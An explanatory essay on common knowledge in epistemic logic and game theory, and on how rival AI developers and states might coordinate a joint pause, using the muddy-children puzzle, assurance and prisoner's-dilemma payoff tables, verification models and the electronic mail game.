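# Creating common knowledge of safety commitments among rival AI developers and states

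## What common knowledge is and how it differs from everyone knowing

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists developed the idea, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, to explain how people act together when each person's best move depends on what the others will do. The companies and governments that build the most capable AI systems are in that position whenever one of them considers slowing down. A developer that pauses alone may let a rival take the lead, so each one's willingness to pause depends on what it expects the other to do.

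The boards of two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, privately adopt the same policy. Each company will stop training larger models if it can count on the other to stop, and will otherwise continue. Neither board announces its policy, so neither company knows about the other's, and both keep racing.

Now suppose a former Birch employee describes Birch's policy to Alder's managers, and in the same week somebody from Alder describes Alder's policy to Birch's managers. Each company now knows that the other would stop, but only if it felt sure enough that its rival would stop too. As far as Alder's managers can tell, Birch has heard nothing about Alder's policy, so Birch presumably expects a race and will race, and Alder had better race too. Birch's managers reason the same way about Alder. Both companies race, even though each knows that the other would rather stop.

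Another leak doesn't solve this problem. Suppose Alder learns that Birch knows Alder's policy, and Birch learns that Alder knows Birch's. Alder must now ask whether Birch realizes that Alder knows Birch's policy. If Birch doesn't, it will assume that Alder expects a race, and so Birch will race. Each new leak settles one question and raises the same question a level higher. The economist Thomas Schelling identified this regress in the case of a couple who lose each other in a department store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) writes it out: the husband will go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that his wife will go there, she will go only if she is confident enough that he will, and so on. Common knowledge that both will go there would end the regress. Common knowledge that Alder and Birch are both willing to stop is weaker. It makes a joint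 pause possible but doesn't guarantee one, because two willing companies will still race if both expect a race.

### Counting the levels

Logicians number the levels. A group has first-order mutual knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact. It has second-order mutual knowledge when everyone knows that everyone knows the fact, and *n*th-order mutual knowledge when the words "everyone knows that" can stand *n* times in front of the fact and the sentence is still true. The computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write E*p* for "everyone knows *p*", E²*p* for "everyone knows that everyone knows *p*", and so on. Common knowledge, C*p*, is then the whole endless list at once:

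C*p* = E*p* and E²*p* and E³*p* and …

The first pair of leaks gave Alder and Birch first-order mutual knowledge of their two policies, and the second pair gave them second-order mutual knowledge. Even if they traded leaks for years, they would reach only a finite number of the levels on the list.

People easily reach common knowledge all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which each student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, perhaps thinking that nobody else knows. When one student says so out loud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the lateness becomes common knowledge in the room. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the economist Robert Aumann (1976) gives a general rule that if two people are both present when something happens, and see each other there, it becomes common knowledge between them.

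Common knowledge can also be defined through public events. In the strict sense, a public event is one that cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has happened. If *p* is the statement that such an event has happened, then *p* and E*p* (everyone knows *p*) are true in exactly the same circumstances. Substituting E*p* for *p* shows that E*p* and E²*p* are also true in the same circumstances, and repeating the substitution gives the rest of the list, so a public event is common knowledge whenever it happens. The converse also holds in the standard model of knowledge, where anything that is common knowledge follows from some public event. To find out whether rivals have common knowledge of a pledge, one can therefore look for such an event instead of checking each level of the list.

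### Three muddy children

Saying what everybody already knows can change what people do. The standard demonstration is a puzzle that Halpern and Moses take from the logician Jon Barwise. Three children, Anne, Bill and Cath, have been playing outside. Each can see mud on the others' foreheads but not on their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time.

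If only Anne is muddy, she sees two clean faces and says yes to the first question.

If Anne and Bill are muddy, Anne sees mud on Bill and none on Cath. She reasons that if she is clean, Bill sees no mud and will say yes to the first question. When he says no, she concludes that she is muddy and says yes to the second question. Bill reasons the same way about her and says yes at the same time.

If all three are muddy, Anne sees two muddy faces and again supposes that she is clean. Bill and Cath would then be the only muddy ones, and both would say yes to the second question. When they don't, Anne concludes that she is muddy. Bill and Cath reason the same way, so all three say yes to the third question.

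Without the father's announcement, three muddy children would answer no forever, even though each can see two muddy foreheads and so already knows what he would have announced. Their reasoning depends on the case of a single muddy child. If Anne alone is muddy and has heard no announcement, she sees two clean faces, has no reason to think that anyone is muddy, and says no. Anne therefore learns nothing from Bill's "no" in the two-child case, and the children learn nothing when nobody says yes to the second question in the three-child case.

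Under Aumann's formal definition, a fact is common knowledge only if it holds in every situation that a chain of any length can reach, starting from the actual situation and moving at each step to one that somebody cannot rule out. All three children are muddy, but before the father speaks, Anne cannot rule out that she is clean. If she were, Bill would see mud only on Cath and could not rule out that he was clean too. In the situation that Anne imagines Bill imagining, Cath would see two clean faces and could not rule out that nobody was muddy. So Anne does not know that Bill knows that Cath knows that somebody is muddy. By speaking to all three together, the father removes the no-mud situation from every chain.

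| Muddy children | Mutual knowledge of "someone is muddy" before the father speaks | What the muddy children need | They say yes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None (the muddy child sees no mud) | First-order | The first question |
| Two | First-order | Second-order | The second question |
| Three | Second-order | Third-order | The third question |

In every row the children are exactly one level short. Alder and Birch are worse off, since no finite level ends their regress.

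How people are told something matters as much as what they are told. Halpern and Moses point out that the father's words would not have helped if he had taken each of the three aside without the others noticing. In *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, the logician Hans van Ditmarsch (2026) describes a version in which the father promises each child a private envelope with information about the mud, without saying when it will come. Anne and Bill are muddy, and all the envelopes arrive before the first request to step forward. Nobody steps forward. At the second request, Anne cannot tell whether Bill stayed put because he saw mud on her or because his envelope had not come yet. Bill has the same doubt about Anne, so neither steps forward, however often the father asks. A government that briefs each developer separately on its rivals' willingness to pause creates the same uncertainty, because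 no developer can tell whether the others have been briefed.

### What an event needs in order to create common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis, in his 1969 book *Convention*, set out what a situation must be like to generate the endless list. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, reproduces the definition, which has three clauses, together with a further premise about shared standards of reasoning that Lewis needs to make it work. In plain words:

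1. All the parties observe the event.
2. All of them can tell from the event that the others observe it.
3. All of them draw the same conclusion from it.
4. All of them know that they reason alike.

Suppose that at a meeting with Birch's chief executive, Alder's offers to stop if Birch does. People from both companies witness this and conclude that Alder has made the offer. Each side can see that the other was in the room and knows that the other reasons as it does, so each can infer that the other has reached the same conclusion. The meeting gives both sides grounds for that inference too, so each can count on the other to have made it, and the same step takes them up another level. Lewis more or less took this step for granted. Vromen notes that he gave no formal proof of it, and later philosophers have had to add assumptions to justify it. All of them rely on the fourth condition.

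Among rivals, the third and fourth conditions are probably the fragile ones. Even if Alder and Birch hear the same words in the same room, Alder may take "pause" to mean that nobody trains a larger model, while Birch takes it to mean that nobody releases one. Or both may read the word in the same strict way while each suspects the other of a looser reading, which does as much harm as a real difference. Two laboratories whose staff move between them can more easily take shared reasoning for granted than an American company and a Chinese ministry can.

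An old objection to this account is that nobody can hold infinitely many beliefs about beliefs. Lewis answered by appealing to reasons to believe, which are not mental states. The meeting gives people reasons for as many levels of belief as they care to work out, and most will stop at two or three. Whether a pause could work with only some of the levels is a separate question.

A more serious gap, for present purposes, is that the four conditions don't guarantee truth. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what everyone has reason to believe may be false. A bluff delivered to a full room meets the conditions for common knowledge that the words were spoken. For the room to have common knowledge that the speaker means them, the speaker must also be credible. Credibility is therefore a fifth requirement, and the classic examples assume it. In Aumann's example, two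 people tell each other their probability estimates, which become common knowledge if the two "trust each other". *Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle (work in progress)* (2023) includes common knowledge of the father's truthfulness among the puzzle's starting assumptions.

The children's trust in their father has to be common knowledge. Suppose Anne and Bill are the muddy ones, and both believe him. If Anne suspects that Bill thinks their father is teasing, she can't infer anything from Bill's silence, so she can't work out that she is muddy. In the same way, Birch might believe Alder's offer and still race, because it thinks Alder doubts that Birch believes it. The reasoning also depends on the participants' own honesty. In a variant that van Ditmarsch describes, only Anne is muddy, but she dishonestly fails to step forward. Bill and Cath, both clean, each conclude that they must be muddy,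 and both step forward at the next request.

### Four facts that rivals might commonly know

At the end of 2026, the real counterparts of Alder and Birch are a handful of companies and two governments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the six American signatories of a voluntary accord with the Trump administration: SpaceX, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The United States and Chinese governments could each restrain their own developers, and each worries about the other's. A safety commitment is a stated promise by any of these parties to test, restrict, slow or stop AI development under given conditions. Many existing commitments concern testing and disclosure, like the pledges that fifteen companies gave the White House in 2023. Akin Gump's *White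 House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) summarizes those pledges as covering tests before release, cybersecurity, labels on AI-generated content and the sharing of information about risks. Others concern oversight, such as the accord's deadline for hiring outside auditors. A more demanding kind requires a developer to stop or add safeguards when a model reaches a measured capability threshold, and a conditional pledge requires it to act if named rivals do the same.

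"Common knowledge of a safety commitment" could mean four different things. It could be common knowledge among the rivals that someone made the commitment, what it requires, that its maker is keeping it, or that the danger it addresses is real. Any one of these can easily be common knowledge without the others.

It is easiest to establish as common knowledge that a party made a commitment, because this happens at a specific time and a single announcement that everyone watches is enough. It is harder to establish what the commitment requires, which depends entirely on the third and fourth conditions. The rivals may all have the text and still not know whether they interpret "minimum standards" or "severe risk" the same way.

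Compliance is even harder to make common knowledge, because it has to continue from week to week, mostly inside data centers that rivals cannot enter. An announcement in March is poor evidence of compliance in August. Private checking does not produce common knowledge either. If Alder's intelligence work convinces it that Birch has stopped, Birch still does not know that Alder is convinced, and may go on expecting Alder to race. They would need to check repeatedly, in a way that both can see.

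Rivals' beliefs about how dangerous AI is affect whether they trust each other's safety commitments. A company that thinks its rival doesn't take the danger seriously will expect that rival to cheat on a pause, whatever it has signed. Stating one's fears in public only partly solves this, because rivals may not believe them. Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. The heads of AI companies openly disagree about how dangerous their work is, so either they started from different assumptions or they don't quite take one another's stated estimates at face value. The second would not be surprising among commercial rivals, and Aumann himself allows that even people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

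Aumann also uses a coin of unknown bias to show how little an estimate conveys on its own. Two people each toss the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But suppose each may have tossed the coin several times, and neither knows how many times the other did. Three heads and a tail also give 2/3, and three tails and a head give 1/3, so neither can tell how much evidence the other's estimate rests on or how far to move toward it. Aumann shows that they would still converge if they kept announcing revised estimates. But this requires equal priors and complete trust, and rivals who lack that trust would do better to watch the tosses together.

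## When common knowledge can make a pause possible

Alder and Birch race because each expects the other to race, although both would rather stop together. Many people who want to slow AI development think that real companies and governments are in the same position, and that common knowledge could get them out of it. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI disaster would harm every developer and country, including the one that caused it.
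2. Each of them would therefore rather pause together than race together.
3. Each doubts that the others would pause.
4. Common knowledge of everyone's willingness would remove the doubt.

Even if all four are true, a pause may still fail, because a company can prefer a joint pause to a joint race but prefer most of all to race while its rivals pause.

### How sure Alder must be

Suppose Alder and Birch each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a company, taking into account profits, standing and the risk of disaster.

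| | Birch pauses | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | Alder 4, Birch 4 | Alder 0, Birch 3 |
| Alder races | Alder 3, Birch 0 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

Alder does better by matching Birch's choice. If Birch pauses, Alder gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It has two equilibria, both companies pausing and both racing, because in each case neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

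Let *p* be the probability Alder assigns to Birch pausing. Pausing is then worth 4*p* to Alder on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. This threshold of 2/3 is Alder's required confidence. If Alder thinks Birch is equally likely to pause or race, it expects 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, so it races.

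More rivals make this harder. Suppose Alder has five, and the pause fails if any one of them races, just as it would with Birch. Alder needs to be two-thirds sure that all five will pause. If it treats their choices as independent, it needs to be about 92 percent sure of each one (the fifth root of 2/3). Being 90 percent sure of each leaves only a 59 percent chance that all five pause. But rivals who watch one another closely may not choose independently. If the five always made the same choice, being two-thirds sure of any one of them would be enough.

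The required confidence also depends on how much better the joint pause is than the race. If the joint pause were worth 10 to each company instead of 4, Alder would need only 2/9 confidence that its rival will pause. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses payoffs like these for a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Each state gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state needs only 1/9 confidence that its rival will show restraint.

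Common knowledge of the payoff table, like common knowledge of willingness to pause, leaves both equilibria open. Common knowledge of a plan helps the two sides settle on one. If each side expects the other to stop on the first of March, stopping that day is the best choice for both.

Announcing the plan doesn't prove that anyone will follow it. Birch has a reason to promise a pause even if it intends to race, because racing gets it 3 if Alder pauses and only 2 if Alder races. Still, if Birch expects Alder to believe the promise, Birch does best by keeping it.

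### When each would rather race alone

Suppose the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because a clear lead would let a company dominate its market. If Birch pauses, Alder gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If Birch races, Alder gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for Alder whatever Birch does, although both companies would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Pausing would be Alder's best choice only if 4*p* ≥ 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which requires a *p* of at least 2, an impossible probability. Alder would race even if it were certain that Birch would pause, so common knowledge of Birch's willingness to pause can't help.

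Verification can help, if it makes racing alone less attractive. Suppose that inspectors detect a lone racer with probability *d*, and that detection costs the racer 3 through sanctions or lost business. Racing alone is now worth 5 − 3*d* on average. Against a pausing rival, pausing is the better choice only if 4 > 5 − 3*d*, so only if *d* is above 1/3. The required confidence comes from the same comparison as before:

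4*p* ≥ (5 − 3*d*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≥ 2/(1 + 3*d*)

| Chance of detecting a lone racer | Average payoff from racing alone | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Impossible to reach |
| 1/3 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Verification makes a joint pause an equilibrium. But even with perfect detection, two companies that expect each other to race will still race, because a company that pauses while the other races gets a payoff of 0. Common knowledge helps them settle on the pause.

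The quality of the inspections needs to be common knowledge too. Suppose they would catch a cheat half the time, but Birch thinks they would do so only one time in five. Birch then expects 4.4 from racing alone, so it will race. If Birch has the odds right but Alder thinks Birch has them wrong, Alder will expect Birch to race and will race too.

So far, detection has punished the racer without helping the company that paused. If Alder learns of the cheating early enough to restart and draw level, it gets 2 instead of 0 whenever inspectors catch Birch. The required confidence then falls to 2(1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*), which is 2/3 instead of 0.8 when *d* is 0.5. The minimum for *d* is still 1/3. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of restraint between the United States and China, the central condition for an agreement to work is that each country can act in time when the other secretly advances.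 Cheaper monitoring and faster responses can make cooperation last longer.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows, in a model of two firms, that faster detection can also do harm. Each firm advances its technology until it stops for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Each suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops. With too little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, they may race to disaster or stop together on an agreed date, but the agreed stop works only if neither firm prefers to keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped. Faster detection makes waiting for that proof less dangerous, so each firm is more tempted to let the other stop first, which can undermine the agreement.

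In one example, each firm thinks its rival has only about an 8 percent chance of being rational. That can still be enough for both to stop, because a joint stop is worth about eight and a half times as much as a race. The firms can stop together on an agreed date if news of a stop is delayed by more than about 2.3 times the average wait for a disaster. With a shorter delay, the agreed stop breaks down. It becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first and count on the other to follow only when the delay is less than about 0.56 times that average wait.

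### What repeated play changes

Real developers decide again and again whether to keep going. Suppose the companies play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone racer gets 5 and inspectors impose no penalty, round after round and see each other's past choices. Each company pauses until the other races, then races forever, a rule economists call a grim trigger. If Alder cheats now, it gets 5 instead of 4 in this round, a gain of 1, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time.

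Let δ be the weight Alder gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. The weight is below 1 if Alder is impatient or thinks there may be no next round. Alder does at least as well by keeping the pause as by breaking it when 1 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) applies the general form of this condition to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people across all fields. Young also assumes that audits have an 80 percent chance of catching a cheat, although the formula is for perfect monitoring. In Alder and Birch's game, an 80 percent chance of discovery in each round raises the minimum δ only slightly, to about 0.38. With a 10 percent chance, the minimum is 0.83, and an impatient company would cheat.

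Repetition doesn't remove the need for confidence in the rival. Take δ = 0.6 and perfect monitoring, and compare following the trigger rule with always racing:

| | Birch follows the rule | Birch always races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder follows the rule | Alder 10, Birch 10 | Alder 3, Birch 8 |
| Alder always races | Alder 8, Birch 3 | Alder 5, Birch 5 |

These totals make an assurance game with a required confidence of 1/2. Common knowledge, which was useless in the single round, matters again.

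All this depends on having later rounds in which to punish cheating. If a few months' lead in AI became permanent, the first successful cheat would decide the race, so the threat of racing later would not deter anyone.

### Do the four premises hold?

Rivals share some of the dangers of AI but not others. If a developer lost control of a superintelligent system, its rivals would suffer along with it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around that kind of disaster. But many outcomes governments fear from AI, such as a rival's military dominance, hurt one side and benefit the other. Beliefs also matter, because a company that trusts only its own safety methods will see the danger as coming from its rivals and may conclude that it should win the race.

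There is some direct evidence that company leaders would rather pause together. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026 someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, saying, "I would prefer that." Neither risked anything by saying so, but both spoke in public, where the other leading developers could hear. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

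Their companies' finances, however, discourage a pause. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such commitments loses money in a pause even if all its rivals pause too. This lowers the 4 in the payoff table. If it fell below 2, the company would prefer a joint race to a joint pause, a situation game theorists call a deadlock, and the argument for a pause would fail at its second premise.

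Whether the company will pause can depend on how likely it thinks disaster is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development always scores more in any single round, even when both players choose it. Over a whole race, two players who always choose safety average 59 points each. Two who never choose it average 68 if no disaster wipes out their winnings, so joint safety has the higher expected score only if the risk of disaster is above 9/68, or about 13 percent.

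Katzke and Futerman show how states that fear disaster can still race if they doubt that their rivals will hold back. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control. It will build, accepting a 10 percent risk to avoid a 20 percent one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would too.

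Common knowledge removes this doubt only if the doubt is mistaken. If China is willing to hold back and builds only because it expects the United States to build, both countries benefit from learning of each other's willingness in a way that both can see. But if China would build regardless of what the United States did, better information would only confirm American fears.

### The dispute over which game it is

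In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies were calling on Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone might be safer slowing down together but whoever slowed alone would risk defeat. Those facts fit an assurance game equally well, since a lone pauser gets 0 in both of Alder and Birch's games. The games differ in what a company would do if it knew that its rivals had stopped, which Axios did not report.

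Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that the AGI race is a prisoner's dilemma. They set out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. This ranking assumes that the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the winner might not gain such dominance, and that racing increases several dangers to the winner itself, including war and loss of control. Either point lowers the payoff for racing alone, and if that payoff falls below 3, the game becomes an assurance game. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race.

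*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, uses a simple model to work out where one game turns into the other. Whoever builds superintelligence first either controls it and gains *W*, or loses control of it, with probability *q*, and both sides suffer a disaster of size *D*. If neither side builds, both get 0. Racing against a rival that has paused is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. Pausing is better when this is negative:

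*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

The crossover is at a 50 percent chance of disaster if disaster is as bad as victory is good, and at 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad. Above the crossover, the race is an assurance game. The essay points out that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, and concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by the company heads' own estimates.

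A pause becomes possible at the crossover, but it still requires confidence that the rival will pause too. In the essay's model the required confidence is (1 − *q*)*W*/*qD*. If disaster (*D*) is nine times as bad as victory (*W*) is good, a leader who puts the probability of disaster (*q*) at 11 percent must be about 90 percent sure that the rival will pause, while one who puts it at 20 percent needs to be only about 44 percent sure. Leaders just above the crossover are in an assurance game, but they have to be nearly certain of the rival before they will pause.

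The essay quotes two sceptics of a pause. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable, because a country that fell months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash argued that if a rival secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it, a country that had held back would have no way to retaliate. The essay replies that the fear of losing never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, because the crossover concerns a rival that has paused, and nobody can lose to such a rival. But that fear does raise the required confidence. In the 20 percent example, the required confidence is 44 percent if losing is as bad as winning is good, and 62 percent if losing is three times as bad.

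Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, had argued in several earlier posts that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. People who take this view sometimes ask why a pause would be difficult, since only a handful of people run the leading companies, several of them say they fear disaster, and they could talk to one another. One difficulty is that chief executives who want to pause may not be able to, because investors and boards put them in charge expecting rapid progress. Another is that a deal among American companies would leave out China.

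Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, believes a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The institute doubted that China would wait and pointed to the chief executive of Alibaba, who announced plans for superintelligence and investments of over $53 billion shortly after a public call to prohibit superintelligence. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Amodei considers far-reaching global agreements unlikely and thinks that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that if the country behind keeps racing, some domestic limits on speed can lower the leading country's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world as a whole.

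These are strong objections to pausing alone but weaker ones to a joint pause, because even if China were willing to stop if the United States did, it would still invest heavily while it expected a race. An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma both predict racing under present conditions, so we can't tell from the race which game the two countries are in. The best evidence would be how one country behaved when it was confident that the other had stopped, which nobody has yet observed.

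### What formal models add

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented the first formal model of an AI race, in which developers chose how much safety to give up for speed. Competition led them to skimp on safety, and knowing more about one another's progress could make this worse. Each developer chose only once, so the model couldn't be used to study whether rivals would keep to a pause while watching each other.

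Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing, and set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. They find four possible situations, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far apart the two states are. In the first, both states pause out of self-interest. In the second, both race, most often when they are nearly level. The third is an assurance game. In the fourth, the leading state wants to pause, but the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Common knowledge would not produce a pause in this last case, because the leader would be right to fear that its rival would race. Alder and Birch's table leaves this case out because it treats the two companies alike.

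Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is pessimistic about voluntary pledges. In the paper's model, three labs take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the remainder goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. Without a catastrophe, labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

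| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to the final stage | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down and the others respond | 0.06% at one lab, 35% at the others | 69 months at one lab, about 20 at the others | 57% |
| A common rule delays all three by up to a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

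When one lab holds back alone, risk falls only 27 percent as much as it would if a rule held every lab back equally. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold either, because at the slow pace each would gain by speeding up, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds but gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the hazard 33 times as much as a common rule would require. Gan concludes that the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

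Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to spend 50 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. If the risk is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest makes labs race at the assumed speed. The most important assumption for the prospects of a pause, though, is that each lab picks one pace and sticks to it, so no lab can slow down on condition that the others do, or speed up when it finds that another has cheated.

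*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms risk a shared disaster whenever the leading firm is ahead of it. The outcome depends on how large that risk is. At low risk, both firms earn more by racing than by keeping pace with safety research, so they race. At high risk, keeping pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not, because the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate risk, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria, but both firms do better by keeping pace. In one intermediate case, a firm facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so it slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same.

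Common knowledge could matter a great deal in that middle range, provided that the firms can see each other's progress. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh also study this case, assuming that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed delay. If the risk never rises too high, keeping pace is an equilibrium only when the delay is shorter than a certain limit. Beyond that limit, each firm would cheat even if it were sure that the other was keeping pace. At high risk, keeping pace is an equilibrium however long the delay. But with any delay, and at any level of risk, a joint race is also an equilibrium, so two firms that expect a race can still end up in one.

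## How close to common knowledge is close enough

Rivals rarely communicate perfectly. A message may go unread or reach the wrong official, and the sender may never find out. Strict common knowledge allows no such doubt at any level, so a pause that required it would fail whenever a message might have been missed. Computer scientists met this problem in networks of machines that have to act together, and they explain it with a story about two generals.

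### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless it is sure that the other will too. Halpern and Moses ask how long the generals need to arrange an attack on a night when every message happens to get through.

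The two generals never manage to coordinate their attack. General A proposes attacking at dawn but can't tell whether the proposal arrived, so A waits for a confirmation. B sends one but can't tell whether it arrived. B knows that A won't attack without it, so B waits for A to confirm receipt. Each delivered message adds at most one level of mutual knowledge, and the sender of the latest message never knows whether it arrived.

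A short proof shows that no cleverer plan would work. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals can attack. If that number is above zero, whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the message didn't arrive. A smaller number would then have been enough, which is a contradiction. The smallest number must therefore be zero, which means B would have to attack without ever having heard of the attack.

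Halpern and Moses conclude that generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack when it happens. They also conclude that messages can't create common knowledge if any message may fail. *Common knowledge revisited* states the second result more exactly: in such a system, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have been common knowledge without any communication.

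These generals insist on certainty that both will attack, but most people would accept a high probability. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, show that a high probability is easy to achieve if the generals can be trusted to follow orders. The first general attacks after sending one message, the second attacks after receiving it, and the plan fails only if that message is lost. Rival companies are harder to coordinate because each will reconsider its own interests when the time comes to act.

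### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) studies players who each maximize their own expected payoff. In a version with Alder and Birch, Alder runs a test that shows whether the next generation of models is dangerous. Before the test, both companies put the chance of danger at 50 percent. If the models are dangerous, the companies face the earlier assurance game: 4 each for a joint pause, 2 each for a joint race, 3 for racing alone and 0 for pausing alone. Each company then needs to be at least 2/3 sure that the other will pause for pausing to be worthwhile. If the models are safe, a company gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing, whatever its rival does.

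Only Alder sees the test result. If it shows danger, Alder's computer sends Birch a message. Birch's computer automatically confirms it, Alder's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 5% chance of being lost, so 19 get through on average. Each company then sees how many messages it received and chooses whether to pause.

1. The test finds no danger. Alder races and sends nothing.
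2. Birch has received nothing. Either the models are safe (probability 0.5), or they are dangerous and Alder's message went astray (0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025). Birch is 0.5/0.525, or about 95 percent, sure that the models are safe, so it races.
3. Alder has found danger but received no confirmation. Either its message went astray (0.05), or the message arrived and Birch's confirmation went astray (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). The probability that Alder's own message failed is 0.05/0.0975, which equals 1/(2 − 0.05), or about 0.51. If it failed, Birch has received nothing and will race. Alder can therefore be at most 49 percent sure that Birch will pause. It needs to be 67 percent sure, so it races.
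4. Birch has received Alder's message, but no reply to its own confirmation. By the same calculation, there is a 0.51 probability that the confirmation went astray. If it did, Alder is in the position described in step 3 and will race, so Birch races too.

The same argument applies after any number of messages. A company waiting for a confirmation thinks it more likely than not that its own last message was lost, because the reply could be lost only if that message had arrived. Two companies that have exchanged 19 messages therefore still race, as they would if they had exchanged none. A more reliable network doesn't help, because even if only one message in a million were lost, the probability that the company's last message was the one lost would still be slightly above one half.

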